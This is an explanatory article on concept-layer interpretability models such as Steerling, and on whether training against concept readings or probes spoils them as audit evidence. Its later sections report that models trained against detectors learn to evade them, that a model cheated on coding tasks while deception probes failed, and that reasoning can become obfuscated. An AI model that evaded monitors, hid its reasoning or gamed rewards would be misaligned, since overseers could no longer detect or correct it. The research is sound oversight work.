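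In Steerling itself, the rating was 3.73 before the second stage removed the true values, 3.77 afterwards and 3.81 after instruction training. The benefit apparently lasted after the true values were removed, at least when they were removed late in training. However, no second 8-billion-parameter model was trained without true values for comparison, and the second stage also reduced the size of the training steps to zero, which gave the vectors less chance to drift. The rating also measures only how well the vectors match words, not whether the true values changed what the model does.

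### What the layer costs

All the measurements of the concept layer's effect on performance come from its developer, Guide Labs. The company trained families of small models with and without the layer and compared how quickly their loss fell as computation increased. For models that predict the next token, ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%.

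This does not mean that concepts improve a model. The concept list is the same length at every model size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage, which shrinks as model size increases. Guide Labs concludes that the layer adds a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

The evidence for this at full size is indirect. The small concept models covered a roughly 30-fold range of computation, and Steerling used about 250 times as much as the largest. Extrapolating from their results gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly good, but it was for a model with the concept layer, so it doesn't show how well Steerling would have done without it. Guide Labs also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size that used 2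 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks and the others averaged 48.2–67.3%, but the models also differed in their training data.

Readability seems to improve with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the unlabelled ones, while more training data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. The evidence on separation is mixed. Steerling's overlap score was 1.55 (lower is better), which beat the 2.16 predicted from total computation alone. But a more detailed formula, which treats model size and data separately and fitted the small models better, had predicted 0.62. After instruction training, the score rose to 2.86.

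### Changing a concept in practice

Calculating a concept's immediate effect on one token is easier than using the concept to control a whole text. Guide Labs tested this second use, called steering, on 72 random concepts after the main training run by adding each concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength.

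Having a named concept in the path to the output was not enough to make it a dependable control, probably because the model had not been trained with added concept vectors. Guide Labs therefore included short phases in the second stage that trained the model to respond to them. The steering scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, about level with the earlier result for prompting.

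Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the token scores, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their vectors pointed the opposite way from the concept's. Lowering only the scores that the concept had raised fixed this.

In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the developer, Guide Labs, reports that concept control cut the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. One of the paper's methods copies the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. This would presumably make the model refuse harmless questions too, but the comparison used only harmful prompts, so it did not test this.

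### An outside test on medical cases

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could correct mistakes in medical triage. They gave Steerling 400 short cases, half written by a doctor and half real patient messages. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide, and Steerling detected 51 of those hazards.

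For each case, the researchers looked at the other cases with the same type of hazard and chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between the hazards Steerling had detected and those it had missed. They then set these concepts to various levels and ran the model again. The main results are for the doctor-written cases, where Steerling had missed 85 hazards and detected 47.

| Change to 20 concepts | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
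|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set near the top of their range in detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Steering the hazard concepts did no better than steering random ones (p = 0.84), and both did more harm than good. Basu and colleagues tried setting the hazard concepts to five fixed levels, and zero worked best, although one would expect a model to notice more hazards with these concepts turned up.

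The test was hard for Steerling. Before steering, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could hardly tell them apart, and steering cannot bring out an ability that a model lacks. The released version was also a base model with no instruction training, as Guide Labs notes in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*. Only 8% of Steerling's concepts fall under medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical. Basu and colleagues also chose concepts by statistical association, whereas an auditor with a particular suspicion would start from the labels.

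They tried three other methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that does follow instructions. Linear probes on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, although the model's answers caught only 45% of the hazards. At the highest strength, adding a direction that separated detected from missed hazards corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, fewer than the 7 corrected by a random direction. Swapping in activations typical of detected cases broke as many answers as it fixed.

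Changing features from a sparse autoencoder had no effect, but the autoencoder was trained on fewer than 63,000 tokens, so this is weak evidence about the method in general. The two models are too different for a fair comparison of built-in concepts and directions found later. Still, a concept layer gave no advantage in the one outside test of whether it helps people correct a model.

### Is an ordinary network unreadable?

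Guide Labs argues for keeping the layer partly because the alternative, interpreting a finished network, is weak. Adebayo compares that to "reading tea leaves". He gives the example of saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Fifteen methods for making these maps still produced plausible pictures after the network's last layer was replaced with random numbers. He also cites research in which partly random sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, and training the same autoencoder twice gave different features.

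According to Adebayo, ordinary training rewards correct predictions and leaves the network free to organise its knowledge in any way that works. Guide Labs adds that two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so even a correct explanation of one may not hold for the other. Fixing the list of concepts before training gives every model the same vocabulary, which makes explanations easier to compare, though leakage could still give the same label different meanings in two models.

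Cammarata disputes the premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of ordinary networks, and helped produce some of the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks he and others misread that evidence. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if he counts positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

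He argues that much of the apparent mixing is a neuron coming to respond to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. Even if the percentages are right, they describe single neurons, and an auditor usually wants to know how thousands of neurons together produced an answer. But if he is right, training organises a network in a readable way without concept labels, and Adebayo's explanation is too strong. Each company is building products on its own approach.

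The two approaches also cover different parts of a model. Steerling's layer accounts exactly for the step from the last hidden state to the output. Cammarata's kind of analysis covers the neurons that lead up to that state, and Steerling also has such neurons.

### Keeping the layer or removing it

| | Layer kept | Layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Labelling and extra training, plus about 4% of the parameters in Steerling | The same labelling and training, but no extra parameters at inference |
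| Control | Anyone with access can change a named concept, but the change may not have the intended effect | Someone has to find a direction for the concept first, and may still not get the intended effect |
| Evidence | Exact contributions to the output for the last step, with labels that need checking | Tests of behaviour, and whatever probes and interventions can recover |
| Dependence on the concept list | Named readings exist only for listed concepts, and the rest is in unlabelled units or the residual | An auditor can look for any concept, but the list still influenced the weights |

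With a design like Steerling's, a developer could give users the plain model and give an auditor the version with the concept layer. The layer splits the hidden state into three parts that add up to the original, so detaching it doesn't change the model's answers as long as nobody is steering the model. The auditor could check that the two versions match by comparing their outputs. A full bottleneck with a nonlinear layer does not allow this, because removing the layer would change the model she had examined.

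## Does training on concepts spoil them as audit evidence?

When an auditor reads a concept activation, whether the developer kept the layer or the auditor reattached it, she is reading a number that was itself a target of training. Many people in AI safety think this ruins the activation as evidence. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned that view into a rule that developers should train on a model's final outputs and never on what interpretability tools find inside it, because they need those tools to notice misbehaviour.

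An audit relies on the reading for a concept, such as flattery, to rise and fall with the model's conduct. Training that rewards or penalises the reading can change it without changing the conduct. On this argument, a concept that the developer used in training is weaker evidence afterwards.

Concept readings often don't track the model's behavior to begin with, because of leakage or because the model doesn't use the concept. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) writes that he doesn't trust any lie detector yet. Training can't spoil a reading that never tracked behavior, so the objection matters only for readings that someone has checked against behavior.

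### What training on a test does to the test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 10 of every 100 models are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what their developers intend. An alignment test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. Nine of each pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

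If the developer penalises failing the test during training, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change in its weights to pass, MacDermott expects nearly all the models to pass. A pass would then leave the chance that a model is aligned at about 10%. If the developer instead saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes still has an even chance of being aligned. He compares this to looking for a French speaker. A stranger in the street who can translate a sentence on the spot probably speaks French. If a poster offers a million pounds for the translation, people who don't speak French can look it up and answer too.

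*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, starts from the same rule of probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}.$$

Training on the test can shrink the first factor on the right while raising the second. If it increased the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned even if every model passed, which is better than 50%. The developer would also need to train fewer models, since in MacDermott's example it takes 5.6 on average to get one that passes.

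This reply helps the developer more than the auditor, because the auditor can learn the first factor by running the test but not the second. Training on the test may improve the model while making it harder for the developer to prove that the model is better.

### Where the pressure falls

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that models trained against a detector can learn to evade it. How likely this is depends on whether moving a concept to where the detector misses it would improve the model's score on the training objective.

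When a concept head or bottleneck learns to predict true labels, the optimiser loses by moving the concept out of reach. Let $z$ be the head's raw score for flattery, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its reading as a probability, and $c$ the label, which is 1 if the answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of the usual loss with respect to $z$ is $p - c$. If the developer instead adds a penalty of $\lambda p$ for any sign of flattery, the slope is $\lambda p(1-p)$. Training moves $z$ in the opposite direction to the slope. For a reading of 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$:

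| | The answer flatters | The answer doesn't flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the label | Slope −0.20, so the reading rises | Slope 0.80, so the reading falls |
| Penalising the reading | Slope 0.16, so the reading falls | Slope 0.16, so the reading falls |

The labels move the reading towards the truth, while the penalty lowers it in both cases. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, remarks that a probe whose score feeds into training is the same thing as an extra output head. The target that the developer gave the probe is therefore what matters to the auditor.

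Training on concept labels does rule out one inference an auditor could otherwise make. If an ordinary network represents flattery, its main task probably led it to do so, which is weak evidence that the concept affects the output. In a network with a concept head, the labels alone can explain why the network represents the concept.

Training can also strengthen the link between a reading and the model's behaviour. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) trained language models so that the reasoning they write before an answer would reveal more about the answer. In three models whose written reasoning had become a poor guide, the training restored most or all of its value to a monitor. In models without this problem, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict, both for monitors that read the reasoning and for probes on the activations. The method uses no named concepts,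 but it shows that training on a reading does not always weaken it as evidence.

The objection fits best when the developer penalises a detected concept. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic online comments, and added a frozen probe's reading to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

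The first term rewards accurate prediction of toxic comments and the second rewards a low reading, so any change that lowers the reading without affecting the predictions improves the objective. In a separate experiment, Wehner and Fritz used probes only to choose preference data. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the probe scored as least and most toxic became the chosen and rejected answers, respectively. Before either kind of training, the model gave toxic answers to 22 or 23 of 100 test prompts.

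| Training | Toxic answers out of 100 | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 (not used here) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from 1 or 10 probes | 35 | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| Preference data chosen by a text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
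| Preference data chosen by 1 probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference data chosen by 10 probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The penalty prevented only three toxic answers in 100, and the probes used in it became slightly worse at detecting toxicity. New probes detected it about as well as they did without the penalty, so the model still contained the information. These are single runs of one small model, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy.

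The pressure is less direct if the reading enters only as part of a reward in reinforcement learning. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the standard methods change the weights roughly in proportion to

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of writing that answer. The reading affects the number $R$, but the formula contains no term for how $R$ would change if the activations changed. A penalty therefore makes the penalised answers rarer and does not directly teach the model to write the same answers with different activations. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the group Aether, credits the proof to Taufeeque and colleagues. Byrnes adds a qualification: if a change that avoids the penalty happens by chance, the higher reward makes it more likely to recur.

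A developer can compute the concept reading on a frozen copy of the original model. The reward then depends only on the text, so training cannot raise it merely by changing how the model represents the concept. Training could still change the text in ways that raise the reward without improving the model's conduct.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to train the model to correct or retract its own doubtful claims. Afterwards, their reward probes picked good corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's, though they tested this on only one training run. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the model itself. The rest came from corrections made while it ran with the probes attached, so removing the probes would lose most of the benefit.

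Preventative steering does not penalise a concept reading, so it does not reward the model for evading one, but it can shift the readings. Grant and colleagues' steered model ended up lower along the evil direction than the original model but still gave some evil answers. An auditor using a cut-off from the original model might miss those answers, so she would need to set a new cut-off using labelled answers from the deployed model.

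When a developer chooses data by concept, the model trains on the chosen text and not on the concept readings, so changing how it represents the concept again does not lower the loss. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a typical use. The company ranked preference pairs with a probe, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, and retrained the model. In Wehner and Fritz's preference experiment, toxicity was easier to detect after training on pairs chosen by probes than on pairs chosen by a text classifier. They suggest that the model keeps what the probe detects because it learns to separate answers by the probe's score. This explanation is incomplete, because training on the classifier's pairs also requires separating toxic answers from harmless ones.

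Using a probe to choose training data can also make its readings weaker audit evidence, even if the model's representation of the concept hasn't moved. For example, if 1,000 training examples contain flattery and the developer removes the 900 that the probe detects, the model can learn flattery only from the 100 it missed. The same probe will probably miss that kind of flattery in the audit too.

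### The dispute over interpretability in training

*Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) is an essay by Tom McGrath, co-founder of Goodfire, the company most closely associated with using interpretability in training. It proposes to inspect what a model would learn from each training example and to let the developer choose what it learns. The essay's main rule is not to work against what the model would learn from the data. If the data contain mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, and the developer deletes the pirate direction from the gradient, the model will learn the slang another way, as Grant and colleagues' model did with the evil trait. McGrath says better algorithms exist, but the only one he describes in any detail is the frozen reward probe.

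Nanda argues that the rule could work because training tends to take the easiest route to a low loss. An intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way for the model to do well, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. He also argues that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations.

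A critic in the comments on Nanda's post objects that developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning and the activations. If they train on the activations and then see no sign of misbehaviour there, the critic argues, the model may have improved or the activations may have become misleading, and developers have no deeper level to check to find out which. Nanda replies that "activations" covers many tools. Nonlinear probes may still work after linear ones fail, and a probe for one concept may still work after a probe for another fails. Wehner and Fritz's new probes give this reply a little support, but only for one concept in a small model.

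The same critic worries that companies tend to assume a useful method is harmless until somebody shows otherwise. Nanda says other researchers could easily run the tests, and calls doing so a high priority. This only partly addresses the worry, since a company might adopt a method before the results arrive, and tests on small open models may not apply to the company's own models.

Nanda is more cautious about refitting a probe throughout training, for instance every 100 steps. Each new probe finds the concept wherever it has moved, and the penalty then applies there, so over time training discourages the model from representing the concept in any way a probe can read. One commenter doubted this, arguing that if the representation has so far moved only in ways a new linear probe can follow, it will probably continue to do so. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, refitting made little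 difference to how often models ended up honest, but that doesn't show whether an auditor's later probes would still work.

Byrnes accepts the objection for language models, in which one training process updates everything. He thinks it would be less serious in a system with separate parts for predictions and goals, because readings from the predictions could then shape the goals without changing the predictions. A commenter suggested that gradient routing might create such a division in language models.

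### Concepts kept back for the audit

Both sides agree that at least one measure has to stay out of training. McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing, and says that any such plan needs extensive testing before a company uses it on a leading model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that developers should decide which measures to train on and which to save for evaluation.

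Suppose a developer has labelled examples for 20 concepts related to honesty, trains on 15 of them and reserves five for the audit. Closely related concepts should be kept in the same group. If "flattery" is among the 15, "exaggerated praise" should be too, because training on one would probably change the other. Before training, the auditor fits a probe for each of the 20 concepts, and the developer's training team has no access to the five reserved probes or their labels. The developer also trains a second model on the same data without any concept signal. Afterwards, people label new answers from both models, and the auditor checks how well her original probes still predict those labels.

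If the average AUROC was 0.95 for every group before training, she might find one of these patterns:

| 15 trained concepts | 5 reserved concepts | All 20 in the second model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Training weakened only the readings it used |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | The reserved concepts overlapped with the trained ones |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Ordinary training changed the representations |

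In the first pattern, the auditor can use the five reserved readings as evidence about those five kinds of conduct, but not necessarily about flattery. For the trained concepts, she needs held-out *detectors*, such as probes fitted on other examples, at another layer, or after training.

A reserve fails when it shares a direction with the concepts used in training. Let $r$ be the direction for a reserved concept and $t_i$ the trained directions, all of length 1. If training moves the hidden states of dishonest answers by $-s_i$ along each $t_i$, the reserved reading for those answers changes by

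$$-\sum_i s_i\, (r \cdot t_i).$$

For example, three trained directions at right angles to each other might each have a moderate overlap of 0.5 with $r$. If $s_i = 2$ for all three, the reserved reading falls by 3, even if the answers are as dishonest as before. An auditor might accept each overlap if she checked them one at a time, so she should compare $r$ with all the trained directions together.

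Small overlaps don't prove independence either. Wehner and Fritz's probes pointed in quite different directions, but all of them detected toxicity. The auditor also has to compare which cases the probes miss. In the flattery example, training left 100 cases that the first probe missed. A reserved probe that misses 10% of all flattery would catch about 90 of these if its misses were unrelated to the first probe's, and none if both probes missed the same cases. McGrath concedes that different tools may miss the same things, because the most successful ones so far rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts.

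Readings reserved for audits can also stop working even when training uses no readings at all. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks that it could solve by cheating, with no probe in the reward. The AUROC of their general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, but a new probe fitted to those tasks detected the cheating perfectly. Training on outputs alone can also make a model's written reasoning look safer than its behaviour, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026).

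The reserved concepts gradually become less useful as audit evidence as the developer uses them. If an audit finds a problem with one of the five concepts and the developer trains against that reading, only four remain in reserve. Even if the developer only discards models that fail and tries again, each result influences what they try next. MacDermott thinks discarding and retrying does much less damage than training on the test directly.

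A developer may also train on a reserved signal by accident. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* that technical errors exposed the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to a training signal, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had a similar accident, which Redwood discusses in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. An auditor therefore needs both the developer's list of reserved concepts and a record of the signals used in each training run.
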